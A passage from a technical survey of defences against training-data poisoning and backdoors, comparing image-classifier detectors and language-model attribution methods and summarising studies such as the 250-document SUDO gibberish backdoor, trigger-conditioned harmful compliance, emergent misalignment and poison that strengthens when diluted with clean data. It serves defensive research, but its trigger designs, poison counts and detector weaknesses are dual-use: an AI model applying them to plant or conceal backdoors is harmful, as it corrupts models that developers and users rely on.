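| 5. Clean-label, distorted, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 80.7% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| 6. Clean-label, distorted, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 51.2% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
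| 7. Clean-label, undistorted, 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 77.0% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| 8. Clean-label, undistorted, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 52.3% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

Incompatibility clustering and the strongest-feature search both stopped attacks 1 to 6. Incompatibility clustering has the highest accuracy in these attacks, one to three points above the strongest-feature search. Its lead is almost the same on ordinary images without a trigger, so it mostly reflects how much clean data each method threw away, not how thoroughly each removed the backdoor. The strongest-feature search removed at least 10% of the dataset each time and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 for incompatibility clustering.

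The strongest-feature search and incompatibility clustering differ mainly on attacks 7 and 8. The strongest-feature search had 84.0% against 82.3% for incompatibility clustering on attack 7, and 84.7% against 71.3% on attack 8. After incompatibility clustering, attack 8 still succeeded 26.1% of the time. In both attacks, the attacker put the trigger on correctly labelled images without distorting them first. A model trained on clean data can recognise such images easily, so it is unlikely to vote against them, and training on them probably does little harm to performance on clean data, which would violate the incompatibility assumption. The trigger still strongly affects the model's output, however, and the strongest-feature search looks for strong effects of this kind.

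Spectral signatures did better here than its single success in the other comparison would suggest. On the four clean-label attacks, it was within about half a point of incompatibility clustering or slightly ahead of it, and on attacks 5 and 6 it also beat the strongest-feature search. It needed only one trained model. Its failures were on dirty-label attacks. In attacks 2 and 4, the 2,500 poisoned images make up about a third of the images with the attacker's label, so the average shifts towards them and the scores of poisoned and clean images move closer together. This can't explain attack 1, in which only about 13% of the images with that label were poisoned and the attack still succeeded 73.8% of the time.

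### How fair are the comparisons?

In both comparisons, the researchers who ran the tests had invented one of the methods. Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own version of spectral signatures, used public code for SPECTRE and got the code for incompatibility clustering from its developers. Jin and colleagues adapted the official code for spectral signatures and ran activation clustering with the default settings of a public library. They also helped spectral signatures by choosing the network layer where it removed the most poison in the first scenarios.

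Fixed removal rates make the results harder to interpret. Khaddaj and colleagues raised their removal rate for attack 2 because they knew how much poison it used. Jin and colleagues also used the true amount of poison to set the rate for spectral signatures. At the highest poison rate, they removed 30% of each class instead of 20%. A real defender wouldn't know which setting to use.

The tests are also narrow. Khaddaj and colleagues used a single dataset and one small network, and Jin and colleagues published the comparison with rival methods for only one family of attacks on CIFAR-10. Both studies suggest that the multi-model methods are more reliable than these older detectors on small photographs. Neither shows that this reliability is worth the extra computation, because neither gave the older detectors a similar amount of computation. One-model detectors also did better in some of Lin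 and colleagues' tests, though with help from clean data or tuning.

### Training a special model to expose the poison

Some newer methods train only one or a few models, as the activation-based detectors do, but change the training so that poisoned examples stand out. Confusion Training mixes the suspect data with a small clean dataset that the defender has randomly labeled. The random labels stop the model from learning the ordinary link between images and classes, but not the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. If the model still predicts the label a suspect image came with, that image is probably poisoned.

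ASSET also uses a small clean dataset, but it detects poisoned images by their loss. It trains a model to have a low loss on the clean set and then a high loss on the whole suspect dataset. The two steps roughly cancel out for clean images, but the poisoned images have no counterpart in the clean set, so they end up with a high loss.

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, by Gao, Peng and colleagues, proposes Telltale, which needs no clean data. The defender trains a model as usual and records the loss on every training example after each pass through the data. They keep only the later part of this record, after the model has largely finished learning. They compress it with a small neural network and apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites it as a sum of waves. They then use a clustering algorithm that doesn't require the number of groups in advance to find examples whose loss fluctuates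 differently from the rest.

On CIFAR-10, Telltale found between 97.2% and 99.9% of the poisoned images for four dirty-label triggers, and wrongly flagged at most 0.23% of the clean ones. Gao and colleagues then compared it with ASSET and Confusion Training in three harder tests. The first used Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger that needs only 25 poisoned images in 50,000. The second used a partial backdoor, which works only on images from one class. To create it, the attacker also adds the trigger to images of other classes but leaves their labels correct, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger on them. The third test had no poisoned images.

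| Test | ASSET | Confusion Training | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus: poison found | 90.7% | 12.0% | 95.5% |
| Narcissus: clean images flagged | 1.5% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| Partial backdoor: poison found | 73.4% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| Partial backdoor: clean images flagged | 37.5% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| No poison: clean images flagged | 37.0% | 6.6% | 1.2% |

Each of the two earlier methods failed on an attack that the other handled. The last row may matter more in practice, because most datasets are probably not poisoned. A defender using ASSET would throw away more than a third of a perfectly good dataset and might accuse innocent contributors. (The paper's abstract says that Telltale never flagged more than 0.61% of clean examples, which the 1.24% in this test contradicts.)

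Even with its low error rates, Telltale can give an investigator a list of mostly clean images. In the Narcissus test, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of the clean images, or about 300, and there were only 25 poisoned images to find, so roughly one flagged image in 14 was poisoned. Losing 300 clean images does little harm to a model, but it would be wrong to treat every flagged image as evidence of an attack.

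It isn't clear why the Fourier transform helps so much. When Gao and colleagues left it out, Telltale flagged 40.1% of the clean images. But a Fourier transform alone doesn't change the relative distances between records. The improvement must therefore come from the way Telltale splits the result into the size and timing of each wave, or from the change of scale, since the clustering algorithm uses a fixed radius. If the change of scale is the reason, a different dataset could need a different radius, although Telltale also found at least 94.65% of the poison in Gao and colleagues' tests on sound, text and estimating ages from photographs of faces.

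HARVEY (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025, *Two Sides of the Same Coin*) trains a model to be good at the backdoor and bad at everything else, whereas the usual approach is to try to learn what clean data looks like. It starts with the half of the data that a briefly trained model fits best, then repeatedly trains a reference model on the likely poison while making it unlearn the likely clean images. HARVEY flags an image as poisoned if the reference model gives its label a probability above one half. A last check with an earlier version of the reference model recovers clean images from the attacker's class.

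Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY on six attacks, mostly with 10% of the data poisoned, using two networks on CIFAR-10 and one on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class selection from ImageNet. HARVEY kept the attack success rate below 2% in every case. Each of the four earlier defences they compared it with let at least one attack succeed more than 85% of the time. Two of these, which first try to set aside the clean data, did especially badly with a small network, probably because the network couldn't learn the ordinary task well enough to recognise clean images. A backdoor is easier to learn, so HARVEY depends less on the size of the network.

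On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, about a third of the images that HARVEY rejected were clean, but accuracy on ordinary images was still 93.6%, against 93.7% with no defence. The whole process took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training.

HARVEY relies on the poison being easier to learn than most clean data, at least at the start, which is close to the assumption behind the strongest-feature search. Narcissus was not among the six attacks, and Gao and colleagues found that its poisoned images had a higher loss than clean ones throughout training, so HARVEY's first step would put many of them in the wrong half. A 10% poison rate also makes it easier to build up a pure sample of poison from a mixed one, and 25 poisoned images might be too few for HARVEY to do this.

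Gao and colleagues compared Telltale with ASSET and Confusion Training, while Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARVEY with four defences that need no clean data. Neither comparison includes incompatibility clustering or the strongest-feature search. HARVEY and Telltale may well match those two methods with a small fraction of the computation, but these results don't show whether they do.

### Seven attacks at once

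All of these experiments involve one attack at a time. A dataset from the web could contain poison from several attackers, or from one attacker trying several methods. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, put seven attacks into CIFAR-10 together, six into the German traffic signs and five into Imagenette. The models learned all of the backdoors, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one point. On traffic signs, an attack with a single-pixel trigger failed alone but succeeded more than 90% of the time alongside the others.

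Alex and colleagues then tried eight existing defences, including activation clustering, spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse. On average, the attacks still succeeded 63.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, 74.8% on traffic signs and 41.7% on Imagenette. Among the defences that kept accuracy high, spectral signatures worked best on CIFAR-10, but it failed completely against three attacks.

Assumptions that hold for one attack can fail when there are several. Neural Cleanse looks for a class with an unusually small trigger, so if attackers have targeted most classes, none of the targeted classes looks unusual. Activation clustering divides the images in each class into two groups. If a class contains poisoned images with two different triggers, there are three groups, and the algorithm might put one kind of poisoned image with the clean ones.

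BaDLoss, a defence developed by Alex and colleagues, tracks the loss of each image during training and compares it with the losses of 250 images known to be clean. It removes the images whose losses over time differ most from those of the nearest clean images, whether the model learned them unusually quickly or unusually slowly. Covering both cases matters because the attacks differed in how quickly the model learned their images. The model learned Narcissus images more slowly than clean ones for about ten passes through the training data, and more quickly after that. BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate to 8.0% on CIFAR-10, 10.3% on traffic signs and 19.2% on Imagenette.

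The eight defences did not include incompatibility clustering or the strongest-feature search. Several triggers should be a problem for the strongest-feature search, because only one can be the strongest. Its random starts might still find several groups in practice, but a weak trigger could rank below the strong ones and some natural features. In incompatibility clustering, models vote on each image, so the method could in principle reject many kinds of poison at once, as long as most of the models voting on an image have not learned its trigger. More attackers also means more poison in total, which makes that condition harder to meet.

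### Clean data and other requirements

BaDLoss, ASSET and Confusion Training all need data that the defender can trust, and this requirement may be hard to meet. *Meta-Sift* (2023) reports that a single poisoned example in a supposedly clean reference set can disable a detector. With ASSET, for instance, the model could learn the trigger from that example during the step that lowers the loss on clean data, and the two steps would then cancel for the poisoned data as well.

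Picking reference images at random from the suspect dataset is unreliable. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 250 images has about a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned image. Someone would have to check each image by hand, but many recent attacks use triggers that people can't see. Collecting new photographs is safer but more expensive, and they may differ from the suspect data in ways that cause the detector to make mistakes.

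The table below compares the requirements, excluding the final model that the defender trains on the cleaned data. SPECTRE's entry for clean data is disputable because Gao and colleagues list it as needing some, although robust statistics are meant to work without it. They also report that every earlier detector they reviewed except ASSET is sensitive to the poison rate, even when the defender doesn't have to specify that rate.

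| Method | Models trained | Trusted clean data | Poison rate | Uses activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 1 | No | Not needed, but poison must be the smaller group in its class | Yes |
| Spectral signatures | 1 | No | Upper bound needed | Yes |
| SPECTRE | 1 | Disputed | Needed | Yes |
| Neural Cleanse (finds poisoned models) | 1 | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Confusion Training | 1 or a few | Yes | Not needed, but affects results | No |
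| ASSET | 1 or a few | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Telltale | 1, plus a small network to compress the losses | No | Not needed | No |
| HARVEY | 2, one of them retrained over many rounds | No | Not needed, but mostly tested at 10% | No |
| BaDLoss | 1, partly trained | Yes, 250 images | Not needed, but requires a cut-off | No |
| Incompatibility clustering | 24 on CIFAR-10, plus the clustering | No | Must be below one half | No |
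| Strongest-feature search | 100,000 | No | Helps to set the subset size and the number of images to remove | No |

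## Language models: poison counts and attribution without mass retraining

Khaddaj and colleagues could train 100,000 models because each one took about 40 seconds. Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The largest ones in the experiments below trained on 260 billion tokens each. Training 100,000 such models on random halves of that text would take as much computation as 50,000 training runs on all of it.

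The formula from Lin and colleagues doesn't reduce the number of models needed, even though its estimate grows only slowly with the size of the dataset. If documents average 1,680 tokens, 260 billion tokens make about 155 million documents. With c = 16, the formula gives about 109,000 models to pick out 250 poisoned documents.

The usual alternative to mass retraining is to train one model and use its gradients or activations to estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. This estimate is called an attribution score. Some questions still require real training runs, including how many poisoned documents it takes to give a language model a backdoor.

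### About 250 documents at every size

To answer that question, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained the models (trained them from scratch on general text) at sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount of text, and trained each combination three times with different random seeds.

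Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary one. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, came next, followed by 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary. A model with this backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish.

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which rises as tokens become less predictable. Choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step gives a perplexity of 50. They compared the models' continuations of 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

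The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. When it succeeded, the increase in perplexity at the end of training was above 200. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Halving or doubling the amount of training text for the two smaller models had little effect on the number of poisoned documents required.

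The four model sizes behave more alike with 500 documents than with 250. In Anthropic's published curves, all four rise together with 500 documents and end with increases between about 355 and 460. With 250, the 2-billion-parameter model began to produce gibberish a little before the middle of training. The 600-million-parameter model didn't start until about three-quarters of the way through, and its increase only reached about 240, so 250 documents may be close to the minimum needed for this smallest model.

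The number 250 is specific to this attack, but the pattern also appeared with another one. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack was about equally successful once the model had trained on the same number of poisoned samples. When every sample in a batch was poisoned, however, the attack required about four batches, or roughly 4,100 samples. Putting more poisoned samples in each batch raises the total number required, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, regardless of how much each step contains.

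They found the same thing in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger and to refuse the rest. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results.

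Gibberish is unusually easy to test for, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. By contrast, a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can't show up until later training has taught the model to refuse them. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models larger than 13 billion parameters, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to instil.

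The backdoor might also disappear before anyone uses the model. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues also report that their pretraining attacks did not survive supervised fine-tuning in a test on smaller models. They cite other work where backdoors survived safety training, especially in large models, but those researchers had inserted the backdoors after pretraining.

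### Choosing a subset size without knowing the count

A fixed threshold makes random subsets hard to use. The example below is arithmetic based on these counts, not an experimental result. Suppose an attack needs 250 documents and the attacker has planted exactly 250. A random half of the data contains about 125 of them, give or take about 8, so no subset model learns the backdoor. If the attacker has planted 1,000, each half contains about 500, and every subset model learns it. In both cases the subset models all behave alike, so comparing them can't show which documents matter. The second case is the saturation that Khaddaj and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

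As with images, the useful subsets are those in which the backdoor is close to working. For the gibberish attack, the threshold is between 100 poisoned documents, which failed, and 250, which succeeded.

| Poisoned documents in the dataset | Expected number in a random half | Subset size that would contain 100 to 250 of them |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 125 | 40% to 100% of the data |
| 500 | 250 | 20% to 50% |
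| 1,000 | 500 | 10% to 25% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1% to 2.5% |

The experiment in the first row may be more feasible than it looks, because the true threshold may be lower than the assumed 250 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues tested no totals between 100 and 250, and their larger models began producing gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. If the threshold is near 125, random halves of a dataset with 250 poisoned documents would be close to ideal, because some of the models trained on them would have the backdoor and others wouldn't. An attacker could still spoil the experiment by planting twice as many poisoned documents.

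A defender who doesn't know how many documents are poisoned could try a series of subset sizes, each half the one before. Nine sizes, from 1/2 down to 1/512 of the data, would cover any count from 200 to 128,000. Training one model at each size would take less compute than one full training run. But identifying the poisoned documents takes many models at the right subset size, and a model trained on 1/512 of its usual text has barely learned to write. Such a model could also give a false alarm. Early in training, before the backdoor had formed, the 600-million-parameter models produced text with a perplexity of 200 to 350 after the trigger, probably because the unfamiliar string disrupted their predictions.

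Sampling whole websites instead of single documents could restore the contrast, much as Lin and colleagues sampled ImageNet by web address. If all the poison comes from one site and each subset includes a random half of the sites, half of the subset models train on all the poison and the other half on none. This works equally well for 250 poisoned documents and for 1,000. It stops working if the attacker spreads the documents over hundreds of sites, because sampling sites is then almost the same as sampling documents.

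### Estimating influence from one model

Attribution from a single model starts with an output to explain. Call it B(q; θ), where q is the prompt and θ stands for the model's parameters. B might be the model's raw score for a particular wrong answer. One further step of training on example z changes the parameters to

θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(z; θ),

where ℓ is the model's loss on z, ∇ℓ is the gradient of that loss and η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the output changes by approximately

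B(q; θ′) − B(q; θ) ≈ −η ∇B(q; θ) · ∇ℓ(z; θ).

In gradient similarity, the defender computes one gradient for the output and one for each training example, then uses them to rank the examples by their estimated effect on the output. TracIn, introduced in 2020, computes these estimates at several checkpoints saved during training and adds them up.

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, address a slightly different question. They estimate how the output would change if example z counted a little more in the training loss and the model then settled at its new optimum:

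−∇B(q; θ) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ).

H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Suppose a model has two parameters, an output with gradient (2, 1), and two training examples with loss gradients (−3, 0) and (0, −3). Leaving out η, gradient similarity scores the examples 6 and 3. If the loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, changing the first parameter raises the loss on the rest of the data more than changing the second by the same amount. Dividing by curvatures of 4 and 1 makes the scores 1.5 and 3, which reverses the order.

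For a model with 13 billion parameters, H would have about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out. TRAK came after datamodels and before the newer tools for language models.

The two formulas can disagree even without approximation error. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* shows this with a clothing-image classifier simple enough for exact calculation. The ranking of training examples by the effect of one training step had almost no correlation with the ranking from the inverse Hessian. Rankings by the effect of removing an example also differed from rankings by the effect of giving it more weight. A defender usually wants to know what would happen without the suspect examples, and a high score for extra weight may not show that.

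### Which output to explain

The choice of B also has a large effect. In the backdoor test from *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice science questions with written explanations. About a tenth of the training examples were poisoned by pairing a trigger in a particular context with a wrong answer. Others had the same trigger in different contexts and correct answers, so the trigger alone was not evidence of poison. The attack succeeded 80.9% of the time.

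| Method | Output explained | AUROC | Poisoned share of the top-ranked 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Raw score of the answer | 96.6% | 94.7% |
| TracIn | Loss on the whole response | 87.9% | 56.8% |
| TracIn | Loss on the explanation | 48.8% | 12.1% |
| Gradient similarity | Raw score of the answer | 52.1% | 31.6% |
| TRAK | Raw score of the answer | 52.2% | 26.9% |
| LESS, which uses compressed gradients | Raw score of the answer | 54.6% | 25.9% |
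| Similarity of activations | None | 78.2% | 67.3% |
| Random ranking | None | 50.8% | 10.8% |

TracIn worked very well with the answer's raw score and no better than chance with the loss on the explanation. Only the measured quantity differed, and the error the attacker had caused was not in the explanation. TracIn's lead over plain gradient similarity probably comes from its use of earlier checkpoints. Once a model has learned a poisoned example thoroughly, the loss on that example is small, and the gradient may be too small or noisy to show much about how the model learned it.

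The researchers then removed the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest for the answer's raw score and retrained the model. The attack success rate fell to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy. The retraining result matters more than the AUROC here because it shows that the removed examples caused most of the backdoor in that model.

In a second test, some training examples had wrong answers and others had explanations that didn't match the question. The researchers scored each method by AUPRC, roughly its precision averaged over all levels of recall. For wrong answers, AUPRC was between 0.64 and 0.94 when the methods traced the answer's raw score or its lead over the other answers back to training examples, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when they traced the loss on the explanation. For mismatched explanations, tracing the loss on the explanation worked better. Gradient similarity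 reached 0.596 that way, compared with 0.242 using the answer's lead. A defender therefore has to know which part of a bad output is wrong to choose what to trace.

### Comparing activations

Parameter gradients also vary for reasons unrelated to poison. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* reports that short responses tend to have larger gradients than long ones, which can distort a ranking. Its alternative, representation gradient tracing (RepT), uses the model's hidden activations and the gradients with respect to those activations.

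For each training example, RepT takes the activations at the last token of the prompt and the gradient at the first token of the response, and joins them into one vector. The activations summarise the prompt, and the gradient describes how they would have to change for the model to start producing the response. The example's suspicion score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the vector for the known bad output. RepT uses a single layer, the one whose activations differ most from the previous layer's, or the last layer if none stands out.

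In the backdoor test, 250 of 5,000 instructions began with the letters TY and had responses with altered sentiment. The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, 99.7% to 99.9% of the 250 examples that RepT ranked highest for a bad output were poisoned. For the seven gradient-based alternatives, including influence functions and two versions of TracIn, the figure was between 4% and 8%, compared with 5% for picking at random.

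RepT also did well at finding harmful instructions and factual errors. In one test, 100 of 1,000 examples stated false facts, such as giving the symbol for silver as Na. Between 88% and 98% of the 100 examples RepT ranked highest were planted errors. Tracing harmful examples in Llama-2-7B took RepT 0.37 hours, against about 20 hours for influence functions. On the 70-billion-parameter version it took about five hours, and 98.5% of the top 100 were harmful.

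The backdoor result is impressive, but the test may have been easy for RepT. Every poisoned example contained the trigger and the altered kind of response, as did the bad output, and none of the clean examples did. A method could succeed by finding examples that resemble the bad output, whether or not they caused it. In the Qwen3-8B test, which included harmless examples with the trigger, a simpler method that compares activations wrongly selected 21.2% of them, compared with 10.2% for random selection. RepT's gradients may help it avoid this mistake, but its own backdoor test couldn't show that. RepT also uses the gradient at only the first token of the response, so it may be weaker when a response begins normally and goes wrong later.

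Long responses also make ordinary gradient similarity less effective. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed either 97 or 65 unsafe conversations into a training set of nearly 42,000. They give the unsafe share as below 0.025%, but those counts come to about 0.23% and 0.16%. Much of an unsafe response is ordinary language, so when they combined the gradients of all its tokens, the gradients from ordinary tokens outweighed those from the unsafe ones.

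Pan and colleagues therefore stopped tracing the model's own outputs. They ran a safety classifier over the training data to get fewer than 200 suspects, checked these by hand, and used the confirmed examples as the target. They then scored each training example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the target's. They report that this improved AUPRC by up to 7.5% over existing detectors. For gender bias, where the outputs were short, they traced the outputs directly and report an improvement of up to 44.1%. The classifier-based method only helps if a classifier and a human reader can recognise some of the bad examples, so it wouldn't find poison that all looks harmless.

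### Do the flagged examples affect other models?

Most of these methods, like that of Lin and colleagues, start from a known failure. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites *Poison Forensics* (2022) as an earlier method for tracing an observed attack to the training examples that caused it. Such methods could not expose the SUDO backdoor in advance, because a model with the backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears.

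Reddy and colleagues started instead from examples of behaviour they wanted to prevent. Fine-tuning on harmless-looking instructions can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, and they wanted to find the instructions responsible. They used 43,469 unsafe responses from an existing safety dataset as targets. They computed gradients only in the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and compressed them to 64 numbers per layer. Processing all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, took about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors.

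They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe responses, then fine-tuned four other models on the rest. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded under an attack called GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | Highest-scoring 20% removed |
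|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% |

This is evidence that the effect persists across models, and in one respect it goes further than the experiments on image classifiers. The same examples, selected with one small model, made models from three families easier to attack, including one more than ten times larger. However, the evidence is for a group of about 188,000 examples, many of which may have had no effect. The size of the group also mattered. When Reddy and colleagues removed 40% of the data, the attack succeeded against Llama 3.2 1B 39.0% of the time, slightly more often than with no removal.

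Nobody had planted these examples, so the experiment doesn't show that a backdoor would behave the same way. A more direct test would be to plant a backdoor, flag suspect examples using a single model, and then fine-tune several base models with and without the flagged examples. That would take a handful of fine-tuning runs instead of 100,000. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* covers part of this test, with a planted backdoor and retraining. It also repeats the attribution on Gemma and Llama models, but that tests whether the method works on each model, not whether examples flagged with one model cause the backdoor in another.

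Other results from Reddy and colleagues suggest that a flagged list won't always carry over from one model to another. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code also makes it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers. The AUROC for separating insecure from secure code was 86.5% with a Mistral model fine-tuned on the insecure code and 60.4% with a Qwen model fine-tuned the same way. Before fine-tuning, it was 43.1% with Mistral and 55.2% with Qwen, so the strong signal in Mistral appeared only after fine-tuning.

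They then swapped the harmful answers between the two fine-tuned models. Mistral's gradients still separated the two kinds of code when the answers came from Qwen, with an AUROC of 83.2%. With Qwen's gradients and Mistral's answers, the AUROC was 24.7%. That is far worse than chance, and a defender who trusted the ranking would have mostly thrown out secure code.

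## Poison whose effect depends on the other data or on the base model

The methods described so far treat a group of training examples as suspect if it has the same effect in separately trained models, and as harmless if it has no effect. Research from 2025 and 2026 found data for which this rule fails. Some poisoned examples have almost no effect unless they are combined with clean examples, and some datasets change one model but not another.

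### Poison that works only when diluted

Clarke and colleagues call the first effect homeopathic learning, after the belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers that a copy of the same model had written. The copy wrote 5,000 of the lists for a user named Michael, under an instruction to answer everything in German. Those 5,000 lists contained no German. It wrote the clean lists for other users, without the instruction.

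After training on the 5,000 Michael lists alone, the model never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean lists, it answered 72.0% of Michael's ordinary questions in German and none of anyone else's. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps still had no effect, so the extra training time was not the cause. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

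They then fixed the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The German rate was 0% with no poison, peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison, and returned to 0% when every list was poisoned. (A second set of runs averaged only 36.7% at the 30% mark, so the height of the peak is uncertain.)

The effect also appeared in three different experiments. In the first, the poisoned examples used names for birds that went out of use after the 19th century, and the model began to answer other questions as if it were still the 19th century. In the second, the poisoned examples were answers that exploited a grading rule, and the trigger was a request for such answers in the system prompt. This experiment measured harmful answers to unrelated questions. The third used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner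 and the label 7, and the test was whether the patch also made the network classify a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7.

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate with poison alone | Rate with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Harmful answers | 970 alone, 194 in the mixture | 776 | 6.7% | 15.7% |
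| Other digits read as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The harmful-answer result is the weakest, because the untrained model already gave such answers 4.3% of the time and Clarke and colleagues report each run at its worst point in training. The persona rates come from a language model judge, which was lenient when checked by hand. The German and digit results don't depend on such a judge.

In the digit experiment, a network trained with poison alone read nearly every patched digit from 0 to 4 as a 7, but it also read 83.5% of those digits as 7s without the patch. It had learned to label these shapes as 7s and had mostly ignored the patch. When clean examples of the same digits are added, the shapes no longer predict a 7, but the patch still does. Adding correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead reduced the backdoor rate to 6.2%, so adding just any correctly labelled data is not enough.

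### How the credit moves to the trigger

Clarke and colleagues offer a toy model based on ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Two things could explain the trait in a poisoned example. One is the task, continuing a list of numbers, and the other is the trigger, the name Michael. Let x be the share of the trait that the model attributes to the task and y the share it attributes to the trigger. With n_p poisoned examples, each showing a trait of size 1, the model chooses x and y to minimise

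n_p(1 − x − y)² + ax² + cy².

The first term only requires x and y to add up to about 1. The penalties a and c determine how they split. A whole task is a much more prominent feature than one name, so a small coefficient on it has a large effect, and a is far smaller than c. The split with the smallest total penalty has ax = cy, which gives the trigger a fraction a/(a + c) of what the model learns. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the trigger gets 3.2%. More poison doesn't change the split. An ordinary chat with Michael contains the name but not the number task, so only y affects it, and the model answers in English.

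A clean example contains the task without the trait, so any credit given to the task is an error there. With n_c clean examples, the sum gains a term q·n_c·x², where q runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. In effect, a becomes a + q·n_c, and the solution is

y = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

With 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, the trigger's share is 0.03 with no clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000. With q = 0, it stays at 0.03.

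The experiments broadly agree about q. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data produced no German answers. In the harmful-answer experiment, a common instruction dataset raised the rate to 9.7%, compared with 15.7% for closely matched clean data, and maths problems did not raise it. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example, so that no trigger remained, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

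They also checked whether training had shifted the activations of two models in the same direction as an instruction to speak German does. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone had moved the activations slightly that way, by 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names. In the model trained on the mixture, the shift for Michael was 600 units, and the shift for other names was almost at right angles to the German direction. This is roughly what the toy model predicts.

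Some results don't fit the formula. Under the formula, poison alone should never give the trigger more than a few percent of the credit, but Gemma-3-4b-it, another small open model, answered Michael in German when trained on 50,000 or more poisoned lists and no clean data. The formula's predictions also change smoothly, whereas Qwen3-8B with 100,000 clean lists learned the backdoor from 500 poisoned lists and showed no sign of it with 400. Clarke and colleagues connect this threshold to the size of the batches in which the model processes data, which the formula doesn't include.

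Dilution doesn't strengthen every poison, either. When Clarke and colleagues used risky financial advice as the poison, it made the model misaligned on its own, and adding clean data mostly confined the bad behaviour to prompts with the trigger. Most of the attacks described earlier also work without specially matched clean data. Apart from the digit reader, the evidence for homeopathic learning comes from fine-tuning two small language models, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining.

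### Does clean data count as compatible with this poison?

The theorem behind incompatibility clustering assumes that clean data doesn't help a model learn the poison. That assumption fails badly for this kind of poison if we measure learning by whether the attacker's goal is achieved.

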